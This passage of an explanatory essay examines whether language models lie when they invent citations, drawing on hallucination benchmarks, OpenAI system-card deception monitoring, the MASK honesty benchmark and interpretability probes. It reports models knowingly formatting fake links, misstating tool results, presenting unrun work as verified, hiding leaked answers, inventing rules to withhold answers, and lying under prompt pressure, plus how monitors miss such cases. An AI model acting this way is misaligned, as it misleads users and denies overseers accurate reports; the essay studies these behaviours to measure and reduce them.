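- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)
- Net score = percentage correct − percentage incorrect

The hallucination rate is based only on the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, instead of abstaining or answering in part. This differs from the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

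Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The approximate figures below follow from these by arithmetic:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum setting) | 68% | About 22% | About 10% | About 69% |
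| Gemini 4 Carbon (high setting) | About 59% | About 5% | About 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it usually guesses when it lacks an answer, while Gemini 4 Carbon usually does not. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

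A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. In September 2026, on the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. The rate can also differ between models that make the same number of errors. If two models each get 22 out of 100 questions wrong, but one gets 68 right and the other 40, their rates are 69% and 37%.

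Developers' positions have changed quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models did well because they hallucinated little, and OpenAI's and xAI's because they were accurate. That same month, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's new model led with a net score of 13 but had a high hallucination rate. Only four of the 40 models scored above zero. By September 2026 the best score on the older questions was 44, for GPT-6 Astra, and Google's models now have the lowest hallucination rates on the new ones. Such large changes within a year suggest that a developer's training strongly affects how much a model guesses.

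The incentives have also moved a little towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test now makes up 10% of the company's main ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. But the test doesn't ask models to cite sources, so a model that does well on it could still make them up.

### Whether a habit of guessing is a motive to deceive

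If training rewards guessing, it might have given models only a habit of guessing, or it might have given them something like the intention to deceive, which the traditional definition of lying requires.

The argument against a motive to deceive is that guessing can raise a model's score without deceiving anyone. A grader with an answer key gives no points for a wrong answer, however convincing it is, so a guess helps only when it is right. Similarly, a student who ticks a box at random in a multiple-choice exam hopes to be right and isn't trying to make the examiner believe anything false. On this view, a made-up citation is an incorrect guess at the real one.

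The case for a motive starts from another comparison that Kalai and colleagues make, with students who bluff in written exams. A bluff works by passing for knowledge. If the grader is a person or a model that doesn't check every detail, a wrong answer can also earn the point. Let f be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer. The expected score for guessing is then:

- p + (1 − p) × f

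A grader with an answer key accepts no wrong answers. But suppose a grader without one accepts 30% of them, and a model has a 10% chance of naming the right study. The model's expected score for naming a study is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and almost three quarters of that comes from wrong answers the grader accepted. This training rewards deceiving people, whether or not the developer intended it.

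The answer depends partly on how carefully graders checked citations during training. Few graders can spend as long on one sentence as Davis did. They probably accept false citations more often than false birthdays, so the case for a motive is stronger for citations than for most other errors.

Even then, the reward only explains how the model acquired the behaviour. The model might have learned to write answers that look scholarly without representing what readers will believe. The test of intention based on the work of Ward and colleagues could help distinguish this from intentional deception.

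Unlike an examiner, who knows that students guess, Davis had no reason to think that ChatGPT was guessing. A guess that is harmless in an exam can mislead someone who takes it for knowledge. A speaker who knows this and still gives no warning is not just guessing but also knowingly risking misleading the listener.

*Abstention geometry*, a post on LessWrong, offers some evidence that a model can fail to act on what it represents. In Llama 3.1 8B, the signal for whether a question has an answer was separate from the model's tendency to abstain. The post compares this to "vincible ignorance", a religious term for knowing the right thing to do and choosing not to. But a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. Davis's question about tweets had an answer, so this signal would not have shown that the AAAS study was missing.

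## Whether the model knows that the source is made up

Davis could see only ChatGPT's answers, so he could not tell what the model represented about the AAAS study when naming it. Reasoning models, which OpenAI began releasing in 2024, provide more evidence because they work through a question in text, called a chain of thought, before answering. If a chain of thought includes a plan to make up a source, the charge of lying is much stronger.

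### What OpenAI found in the reasoning of o1

OpenAI (2024) reported such plans in its September system card (a developer's report on a model's safety testing) for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Researchers collected o1-preview's responses to about 100,000 synthetic prompts, which stood in for real ChatGPT conversations. They then prompted another model, GPT-4o, to look for deception in each chain of thought and answer. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if o1-preview knowingly gave the user incorrect information, or left out something crucial in a way that could create a false belief.

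This monitor flagged 811 of 102,443 responses and gave a reason for each flag. OpenAI grouped the reasons and called the largest group "intentional hallucinations". These were 389 wrong answers, or 0.38% of all responses, where the chain of thought contained some evidence that o1-preview was aware of the error. In December, OpenAI (2024) published a card for the full o1 model, with only 43 intentional hallucinations, or 0.04%:

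| Reason for the flag | September card | December card |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional hallucination | 389 | 43 |
| Unintentional hallucination | 183 | Not listed |
| Overconfident answer | 18 | Not listed |
| Imaginary policy | Not listed | 91 |
| Other | 221 | 46 |
| All flags, out of 102,443 responses | 811 | 180 |

An imaginary policy is a rule, such as a ban on helping with homework, that the model made up and then obeyed by withholding an answer.

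According to both cards, intentional hallucinations happened mainly when users asked for references to articles, websites or books, which the model couldn't easily check without internet search. So the clearest evidence in these tests that the model knowingly said something false comes from cases where it named sources.

It is unclear which model produced the December responses. OpenAI attributes the flags to o1, but also writes that it ran the monitor on responses from o1-preview. The second statement is identical to one in the September card, so it is probably left over from there. If so, o1 did this about a ninth as often as o1-preview. If the responses came from o1-preview, the same test produced two counts for the same model that differ by a factor of nine, and neither is very reliable.

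The monitor's accuracy is also hard to judge. It was right 92% of the time on a small set of deceptive and non-deceptive responses from o1-preview. But if it had wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless responses in the main test, it would have produced more than 8,000 flags instead of 811. Its false alarm rate there must have been much lower, but even a rate of 0.4% would mean about 410 false flags, half of the total. We therefore can't use the 92% figure to work out how many of the 389 cases were genuine. The monitor could also have missed some genuine cases.

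The 0.38% figure also understates the risk to someone who wants references, because it is a share of all responses, and most ChatGPT users ask for something else. OpenAI does not say how many prompts asked for references. If one in a hundred did, and all 389 cases came from those prompts, o1-preview would have knowingly made something up in about 38% of its responses to them.

### Brownies and X-rays

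Each card includes an example of a made-up reference. In the September example, a user had been discussing brownie recipes with o1-preview and asked for more references. The chain of thought included a plan to provide "actual or plausible links", followed by a statement that the model could not retrieve real web addresses and so "should format plausible ones". The answer listed twelve references that, according to OpenAI, do not exist. The first was a recipe for fudgy brownies from Sally's Baking Addiction, a real website, with a link and a description of the tips on the page. The answer did not mention that o1-preview hadn't looked anything up.

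This reasoning shows that o1-preview represented its inability to retrieve addresses and treated "plausible" links as an alternative to actual ones. The model did not write in its reasoning that the links were fake, but it did write down a good reason to doubt them, which it left out of the answer.

The December example is much weaker. The user had been discussing detectors with o1 and asked it to cite papers. OpenAI says the chain of thought suggests that o1 knew it could not find references or make them up, but the excerpt OpenAI printed contains no such admission. In it, o1 only introduces references on the topics discussed and then lists them, starting with a 2018 paper on focusing X-rays, supposedly by D. A. Souza and R. F. Santos in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*.

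OpenAI replaced an earlier part of the reasoning with a short summary. The summary mentions only the choice of topics, but the original text may have contained the admission. OpenAI also searched only briefly for the first paper and, when it didn't find it, concluded that the paper may be a hallucination. The printed text is consistent with o1 misremembering a real paper, like the student who mixes up her sources.

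### Deceiving the user, or guessing

Readers of the September card have disagreed about what the brownie example shows. Some think o1-preview was knowingly deceiving the user. People who ask for references want real ones, and a chatbot can tell you so if you ask it, so made-up links could not satisfy the request. On this view, OpenAI's finding of no deception "for reasons other than satisfying the user request" isn't very reassuring. At the very least, o1-preview failed to check whether its answer was what the user had asked for.

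Others reply that a model can know a page's address without being able to retrieve the page. Language models memorize many web addresses during training and can often reproduce them without a search tool. Sally's Baking Addiction has many brownie recipes, and when one reader asked GPT-4o about the link, it seemed to treat the address as real. GPT-4o is a different model, so this is only weak evidence about o1-preview. Still, a "plausible" link might have been o1-preview's best attempt to remember a real one.

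That reply works better for one link than for twelve. Suppose o1-preview gave each link an 80% chance of being real, and the chances were independent. The probability that all twelve were real would be:

- 0.8¹² ≈ 0.07

It should then have been about 93% sure that at least one link was fake, without believing that any particular one was. A person in that position hasn't lied about any single link, on the traditional definition of lying, but she ought to warn the reader that the list probably contains a fake.

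A further objection is that the chain of thought may not explain the answer. If training rewards answers that look right, o1-preview might have produced a neat list of links whatever it wrote beforehand, and its reasoning could be a rationalization. One user asked o1 to prove a statement and, in another conversation, its opposite. It gave a "proof" both times, which suggests that it generally tends to produce whatever looks like an answer.

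OpenAI calls it an open question whether chains of thought accurately reflect a model's thinking. But even if a chain of thought is a rationalization, it is part of the text from which the model writes its answer. The remark about not being able to retrieve addresses was therefore available to o1-preview when it listed the links. ChatGPT had no such remark to draw on when it named the AAAS.

### Asking about the reference separately

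Researchers can also test whether a model knows a reference is made up by asking about it in a new conversation, where neither the model's earlier answer nor a user's annoyance can affect the reply. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), by Agrawal and colleagues, used this method before reasoning models existed.

They used three versions of a yes-or-no question. The first simply asked whether the reference exists. The second added that a language model or an assistant had generated it, and the third also listed other references for comparison. They added this context because some chatbots are strongly biased towards one answer when a question has a particular wording. They put each version to the model repeatedly, recorded the share of replies containing "yes", and averaged the results:

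- Score = (yes₁ + yes₂ + yes₃) / 3

For example, a model might reply "yes" 90% of the time to the plain question, 60% when told that a language model generated the reference, and 30% when also shown other references. Its score would be 0.6. Someone who asked only the plain question would conclude that the model believed the reference was real, and someone who asked only the third version would conclude the opposite.

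Agrawal and colleagues also checked for consistency by asking indirect questions, such as who wrote a paper rather than whether it exists. Made-up authors are likely to change from one conversation to the next, as in the test that Shanahan and colleagues proposed.

Inconsistent answers are good evidence that the model has no stable memory of the reference, but weaker evidence that it knew this when it first produced the reference. The researcher can compare ten answers and see that they disagree, but the model produces only one of them in each conversation. There might still be some sign of the disagreement within the model, because it would spread its probability over many possible names. But that wouldn't show that the model represents the reference as fake, or that such a representation affects what it writes.

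A "no" to the direct question is better evidence, because the model has then classified its own reference as nonexistent. But spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. People often notice that they have misspelled a word only when they read it back. A model that rejects its own reference afterwards had enough information to catch the error, but may not have used it while writing. The question may also have created the doubt, especially if it mentioned that a language model had generated the reference.

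### Signals in the model's internal activity

What a model writes about a source, in its reasoning or in reply to questions, may not match what it represents internally, so researchers have looked for more direct signs in its internal activity. Experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, and by Lindsey and colleagues in 2025, found signals of whether a model recognizes a name. These signals help predict when the model will make something up, but an unfamiliar source isn't necessarily fake, and a model could fail to recognize a source and still assume it exists, as a librarian might with an unfamiliar journal.

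When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with somebody else's paper, his familiar name probably made the model's internal signal wrongly indicate that it knew the answer. If so, the model failed to produce a warning rather than ignoring one.

A signal that the model represents a statement as false would be more relevant to lying. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested seemed to detect falsehood, but no longer did once the word "not" was added. In Cooney's 2026 work, detectors that were good at catching lies told on instruction did much worse on models with hidden beliefs. Nobody had told o1-preview to lie in the brownie case, and a detector that has learned to recognize a model following an instruction to deceive could easily miss one that makes up links to complete a task. A negative result from such a detector therefore wouldn't show that the model wasn't lying.

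A convincing probe would have to distinguish real references from invented ones as the model writes them, and still work on new subjects and wordings. Changing the signal should also change the model's behaviour, for example by making it add a warning, because otherwise the probe may be detecting a difference that plays no part in what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues managed something like this for recognizing people and films, but recognition is the easier case.

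### Checks on ordinary conversations

OpenAI later extended its monitoring from synthetic prompts to conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, as the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On a set of test conversations, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses.

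These rates are much higher than those for o1, but OpenAI had changed the definition to count any answer that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, including fairly minor cases. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI notes that in many of these cases the model had no relevant source to give. Leaving out a citation is much better than making one up, even if it breaks an instruction.

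OpenAI also trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that it could not complete, and rewarded it for admitting this. In tests with a broken browsing tool, it responded deceptively 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. When the researchers removed the images from questions about images, the rates were 9% and 87%. A missing image or a failed search is apparent from the model's input, so forgetting can't explain why o3 answered as though nothing was wrong. The results show that training can greatly reduce this kind of pretence, but a model that cites from memory gets no such signal that a source is missing.

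OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes an attempt to estimate such behaviour before release. Researchers took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final response to each, and labelled the results automatically. The deceptive behaviours they looked for included "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which earlier OpenAI research had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

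Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared estimates of this kind with what happened after release. They analysed about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. For deceptive behaviours, the grader could read the full chain of thought. Four of their categories are relevant to naming sources:

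| Behaviour | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Information presented as true although the chain of thought indicates that it is not | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Uncertain or incomplete information presented as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstated tool results, or results the model made up | 65.0 | 206.8 |
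| Calculator hacking | Use of the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The GPT-5.4 rate for fabricated facts, about one response in 310 (0.32%), isn't comparable to the 0.38% for o1-preview's intentional hallucinations, although the two figures are close. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from real conversations, a different grader and a model that can search the web. It also covers facts of every kind, and Williams and colleagues do not report how many were references.

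Calculator hacking appears to be the same behaviour the GPT-5.4 card describes. The card's name for it suggests that the model is trying to avoid citations, a motive Williams and colleagues do not mention in their description. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes calculator hacking as a learned behaviour in which GPT-5.1 Thinking called the search tool only superficially, as if it were a calculator. If training rewarded searches, this could be an easy way to collect the reward, with no plan to mislead anyone.

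The effect on users may still resemble that of a false citation, because someone who sees that the chatbot used its browser may assume that the answer came from a web page. The student who copied a footnote from another essay misleads her readers in a similar way. The model's input also includes a record of its tool calls, so it cannot have lost track of what it did as it loses track of its training documents.

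Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of this behaviour per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was about 21 times higher. They also predicted 127.2 cases of fabricated facts, and the actual figure was 322.3. They think most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The pre-release checks in the GPT-5.4 card used an early version of the same method, so they are not strong evidence that a model rarely does these things.

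In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported no calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and 10% less concealed uncertainty than in GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls the rate of fabricated facts very low but says the grader for this category is less precise than the others, which is a reason to be careful with the figure of one in 310 too.

All these counts depend on what models write in their chains of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the reasoning from the grader, their estimates of concealed uncertainty became roughly three times less accurate. People outside the company usually can't see the raw reasoning, so they would have trouble repeating these checks.

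A model could also write less about its doubts without becoming more honest. In tests with broken tools, GPT-5.5 often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though its changes had gone through. GPT-5.6 Sol was less explicit. In the cases the monitor missed, it often treated the failure as temporary or planned to be open about it, then presented unverified work as finished. A model seems less likely to hide its doubts deliberately, at least among the models OpenAI has tested. OpenAI found that when researchers told GPT-5.4 Thinking to change its chain of thought, for example by avoiding certain keywords, it succeeded in only 0.3% of chains 10,000 characters long.

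### Ignorance, doubt and invention

Whether any of this is lying depends on what the model represented about the source when it named it. The evidence supports different answers in different cases:

| What the model seems to represent | Example | Could it be a lie on the traditional definition? | If not believing it true is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of awareness | The X-ray papers, as OpenAI printed the example | Not on this evidence | Not on this evidence |
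| Uncertainty | A word puzzle that o1-preview answered | No | Yes |
| Invention | An equation that GPT-5.6 Sol presented as verified | Yes, if it intended readers to believe it | Yes |

Most false attributions may well show no sign of awareness. The September card lists 389 intentional hallucinations and 183 unintentional ones, but the monitor was designed to detect deception and would have missed most ordinary mistakes. The counts therefore don't show that o1-preview usually knew when it was wrong. The model made many ordinary mistakes, with a hallucination rate of 44% on the short factual questions in SimpleQA.

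The same card includes an overconfident answer to the word puzzle. A user asked o1-preview for a word that fitted six hints, most of which named a publication or a character biography where the word appeared. In its chain of thought, o1-preview settled on "Magic" but noted that it couldn't be sure. It also considered telling the user to check the sources, and tried "Battle" and "Hope" as alternatives. It then answered "Magic" with no sign of doubt and claimed that articles in one of the named publications commonly discuss it.

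Here o1-preview attributed something to a source without evidence, after writing down its doubts. Like the student who guesses at a footnote, it didn't lie under the traditional definition, but it may have lied under Shiffrin's broader one. Only 18 flagged responses were in this group, but concealed uncertainty was far more common in the real conversations with GPT-5.4.

The equation comes from a monitor's summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's work inside OpenAI. The model changed a research draft to present an equation as computed and verified, although, according to the monitor, it "knew it had not" done this. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that its script had inserted the expected value. The claim is much like a made-up citation, except that it credits a result to a calculation instead of a document. If the monitor is right about what the model knew, this case comes closest to meeting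 the belief condition. There is some doubt about that, because the model seems to have discovered only after the challenge that the script never produced the result.

In the brownie example, "plausible ones" could describe links that o1-preview half remembered or links that it was making up, and the printed reasoning doesn't settle which. The reasoning is slight evidence of an intention to deceive, because a fake link needs to look plausible only if someone will take it for a real one. But the model may have learned what references should look like without representing what the reader would believe. A person who fills in a sample form with an invented phone number also makes it look plausible, without trying to fool anyone.

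## How to measure false attribution without confusing error with dishonesty

The brownie links come from a single conversation. To find out how common such cases are, researchers have to check many answers, and the simplest measure is the share of attributions that are false. But this error rate doesn't distinguish sincere mistakes from knowing inventions. Suppose two chatbots each get 30 out of 100 attributions wrong. One internally represents all 30 as correct, while the other internally represents 20 of them as made up and writes them anyway. Their error rates are the same, although only the second could be lying.

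An error rate can also miss dishonesty. A model might make up a study that turns out to exist, much as the prisoner in Sartre's "The Wall" lies about where his comrade is hiding and happens to name the right place. A fact-checker would mark the citation as correct.

### What an audit of answers can establish

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part, in 14 languages. Professional journalists assessed the answers.

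The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. These two figures add up to 51%, so at least 6% of the answers had both.

The 31% figure includes missing and misleading attributions as well as incorrect ones, so it is not a rate of false attribution. Both a true answer without a source and an invented claim credited to a newspaper count towards it. The EBU and BBC say that publishers are particularly concerned about the second kind of error.

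The audit was good at showing differences between products. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. The overall rate was 31%, so if all four assistants answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 17%. Such a large gap may have more to do with how Google built the product, such as when it searched and how it displayed its sources, than with what the underlying model had learned.

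Repeated audits can also show change over time. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 51% of answers had significant issues in a BBC study from February 2025, compared with 37% in the later study. The later study's overall rate was 45%, so the 37% presumably covers only the part that matches the BBC study. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, says that the EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis.

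But the journalist who assesses an answer in this kind of audit can't tell why it is wrong, because different causes can produce the same words. An assistant may credit the BBC with a false claim because it misread a page, filled a gap from memory, or made the claim up and internally represented it as made up.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

To detect dishonesty, researchers also need to measure what the model treats as true when it has no reason to say otherwise. Richard Ren and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built *The MASK Benchmark* around this comparison. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has four steps:

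1. Ask the model about the proposition in neutral terms, three times. If it is a yes-or-no question, add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief, B.
2. In a separate prompt, give the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking for a press statement in which the true figure would be awkward. Its answer is the statement, S.
3. Have another language model read each response and record which answer it commits to, if any.
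4. Compare the results. If S contradicts B, the model has lied. Comparing B with the truth, T, gives its accuracy separately.

If the true poverty rate was 11.4%, a model that believes it was 8% and writes 8% under pressure is inaccurate but honest. A model that believes the correct figure but writes 4% is dishonest, even though its belief is accurate. MASK does not count a response as a lie if the model avoids the question under pressure or has no consistent belief.

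Ren and colleagues tried not to change the model's belief by accident, so they left out prompts claiming that new evidence supports the falsehood. A model that accepted the evidence would no longer be contradicting its own belief. They also left out silly claims and obvious fiction.

They tested 30 widely used models in early 2025. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Honest under pressure | Lied | Accurate beliefs |
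|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 23.0% |

In the remaining cases the model was evasive or had no consistent belief. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (correlation −0.60). So an accuracy test would have given higher scores to many of the models that lied more.

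The tiny Llama model lied less often than any other in the study. That doesn't make it especially honest, since it was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of cases and often had no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues removed the examples where a model had no belief, the negative correlation between computing power and honesty weakened but did not disappear.

They also gave most of the models each pressure prompt ten times. GPT-4o lied at least once on 63.0% of the examples. If it had had a 44.5% chance of lying on every example each time, it would have done so on nearly all of them:

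- 1 − (1 − 0.445)¹⁰ ≈ 0.997

Its lies were therefore concentrated in certain situations. A single lying rate can hide this, and a false-attribution rate that mixes subjects and kinds of request could hide a similar pattern.

Two checks support the method, though neither is perfect. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, the resulting classifications matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the role that had put it under pressure, whether its earlier answer was true. Its replies matched their classification in 83.6% of the clear cases.

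### Why a good MASK score does not rule out invented sources

In MASK, as in the definition that Huan and colleagues used, the prompt supplies the motive to mislead. Ren and colleagues don't check whether the model itself intends to mislead. A model could resist every pressure prompt in MASK and still make up a study in answer to an ordinary question.

MASK's requirement of a consistent belief is a bigger problem for citations. If a model names one journal in its first neutral answer and another in its second, MASK would record no belief, so nothing the model wrote under pressure could count as a lie. This fits the traditional definition, under which the student who guesses at a footnote hasn't lied. But it excludes many false attributions from the test, including some that Shiffrin would call lies.

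MASK also tests only direct statements, not omissions. A citation usually implies that the writer got the claim from that source, and comparing beliefs about poverty rates won't test whether the claim came from there. Researchers could adapt MASK by using propositions about sources, such as "this study reports a 9% increase", but they would still need a way to study answers given without pressure.

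### Honesty and accuracy in Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) gives results for Mythos 5.1 on MASK and on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall.

Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than other recent Claude models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the card, gives honesty rates of 85% for Mythos 5.1, 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. The honesty rate is the percentage of prompts where the model did not contradict its own belief, so Mythos 5.1 contradicted itself about three times as often as Opus 5. With 904 prompts, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

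Anthropic attributes the drop to system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's conversation starts. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write conspiracy theories, such as the claim that aliens built the pyramids, when system prompts steered it towards them. In its chain of thought, it recognized that the claims were false but went along partly because it considered them "low-harm". That is much clearer evidence of disbelief than the reasoning behind the brownie links. It is less clear whether the model intended anyone to believe the claims.

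On the public questions from AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. Mowshowitz reports that it declined to answer only 2% of the time. These figures imply that it answered about 77.5% of the questions correctly and 20.5% incorrectly. (Artificial Analysis reports lower scores for Fable 5.1 on its newer set of questions, which leaves out the easy ones.) Compared with Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 abstained less and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Which of the two looks better therefore depends on the measure, and none of these measures shows whether either model believed its wrong answers.

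Anthropic's card includes two more tests that bear on honesty:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | Worse, 85% against 91% | Worse, 85% against 95% |
| Net factual accuracy | Slightly lower, within the margin of error | Higher |
| Using a leaked answer without saying so | More often, but not significantly | Less often |
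| Misrepresenting files, tool results or user messages | Less often | Less often |

In the leaked-answer test, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solution was already in the files, for example in a newer version of the software, and checked whether the model told the user where its solution came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time, and Opus 5 did so even more often. Opus 5 was therefore worse than Mythos 5.1 at crediting a source it had just read, though it did better when a prompt pushed it to contradict itself. Forgetting during training can't explain the omissions, because the file was available while the model worked. Leaving out the source is not a lie on the traditional definition, but it could mislead a user who assumes the model solved the problem itself.

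The last row of the table comes from an automated audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations per model. Anthropic concludes from the audit that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more honest than its earlier models, the opposite of the MASK result. Mowshowitz objects that one AI system questions another and a third grades the result, with Claude models among the questioners and graders. Even so, the audit is more relevant to invented citations than MASK is, because it includes unprompted deception.

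Honesty scores on MASK have also risen and fallen between releases. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a page whose figures come from reading an earlier card's charts, gives 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for the later Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the 85% figure is not for its newest models.

### Four questions about each attribution

A test of false attribution can combine the fact-checking of an audit with the separate questioning in MASK. For every source a model names, researchers would ask:

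1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it say this?
3. Does the model affirm the attribution when asked separately?
4. Does the answer change with pressure?

The first two questions are about accuracy, and a person can answer them without knowing anything about the model. Researchers should check every attribution in a sample of answers, because the errors people notice and publish are unrepresentative. They should also report how often the model names a source at all. A model that never cites anything has no false attributions, but it would do badly in an audit like the EBU's, which counts missing sources as a fault.

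For the third question, the researchers open a new conversation and ask the model whether the source exists and contains the claim. They repeat this with several wordings, as Agrawal and colleagues did. At least some of the wordings shouldn't mention that a model wrote the citation.

For the fourth, they repeat the original question with two different prompts. One requires a published source. The other allows the model to leave the source out and includes the statement that a false reference is worse than none. This applies the test of intention based on the work of Ward and colleagues.

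For a false attribution, the answers to the third and fourth questions point to different explanations:

| When asked separately | When free to leave the source out | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms the attribution consistently | Still names the source | Honest error |
| Gives changing answers | Names other sources, or none | Guess |
| Disowns it consistently | Still names the source | Failure to use what it can recognize |
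| Disowns it consistently | Leaves the source out | Possible knowing invention |

These readings apply to answers from memory. When a model retrieves pages, researchers would also have to check whether it used the cited page to write its answer or added the citation afterwards.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a model answers questions from memory and makes 200 attributions. Researchers find that 25 name a source that doesn't exist and another 35 name a real source that doesn't contain the claim. That makes 60 false attributions, an error rate of 30%.

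The researchers then ask about all 200 in new conversations. The model disowns 15 of the 60 false attributions, or 25%. It would be tempting to report that it knew about these 15. But it also disowns 14 of the 140 true ones, or 10%, so it sometimes rejects a perfectly good citation. If it does this equally often with false ones, some of the 15 are noise too:

- Expected noise = 60 × 14/140 = 6
- Left for closer study = 15 − 6 = 9

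The 9 is an estimate, and the researchers can't tell which of the 15 make it up, so they have to examine all 15. Noise can affect only the attributions that the model wouldn't have disowned anyway, and allowing for this raises the estimate to 10. The sample is also small, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to all 15.

The calculation assumes that true and false attributions are equally noisy, which could easily be wrong. False attributions probably involve obscure sources more often than true ones do, and a model's answers about obscure sources are likely to be less steady. If the noise rate for the false attributions were 20%, noise would be expected to account for 12 cases, leaving only 3, and at 25% it would leave none. The researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each false attribution with a true one from an equally obscure source.

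The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Some of the 14 true attributions that the model disowned may have been lucky guesses or inventions that happened to be right. If so, the real noise rate is below 10%, and more than 9 of the false attributions deserve study.

The 45 false attributions that the model affirmed are not all honest errors. The model may say "yes" to almost any plausible-looking reference, or it may repeat a claim it internally represents as false. MASK's "doubling down" examples test whether a model stands by its own earlier falsehood.

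The researchers then apply the fourth question by letting the model leave the source out. Suppose it drops 12 of the 15 disowned attributions (80%) but only 21 of the 140 true ones (15%). Then the demand for a reference probably caused many of the inventions. If the model also drops 80% of the true ones, it cites less whenever it is allowed to, and the researchers can learn little from the result about the 15 disowned ones.

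### Knowing at the time

Even if the model consistently rejects the attribution in new conversations, that doesn't prove it knew the attribution was false when it wrote it, since judging a complete citation is easier than producing one. The reversal curse may add to this difference in difficulty. A researcher who asks whether a particular study reports a 9% increase gives the model the source, but when the model wrote the citation, it had to find the source from the claim. It may easily reject the link when given the source, even if it had no sign of the error when it started from the claim.

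Evidence that a model knew its claim was false has to come from the moment it wrote the claim, either from its chain of thought or from its internal activity. Anthropic gives an example of the second kind, from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In a chat with no tools for running code, the model wrote two strategies for a computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one had won decisively in its runs, although there had been no runs. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity at a given token into a written explanation. At the tokens that made the claim, the explanations included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

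This is close to the evidence needed to test for lying, because it comes from the same words as the false claim. But the explanation is generated text and could misdescribe the activity. Anthropic also applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the example can't show how often a model knows that it is making something up.

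## What to call the behaviour, and who answers for it

People who write about false attributions have to call them something, usually without having seen the model's reasoning or internal activity. Most of the common words imply something about what went on inside the model. Take the earlier example, in which a chatbot credits the famous journal J with a finding about tweets and citations that really came from the little-known journal K. This is a spliced attribution, and the available words describe it in different ways:

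| Word | What it implies about the model | When it fits the J and K example |
|---|---|---|
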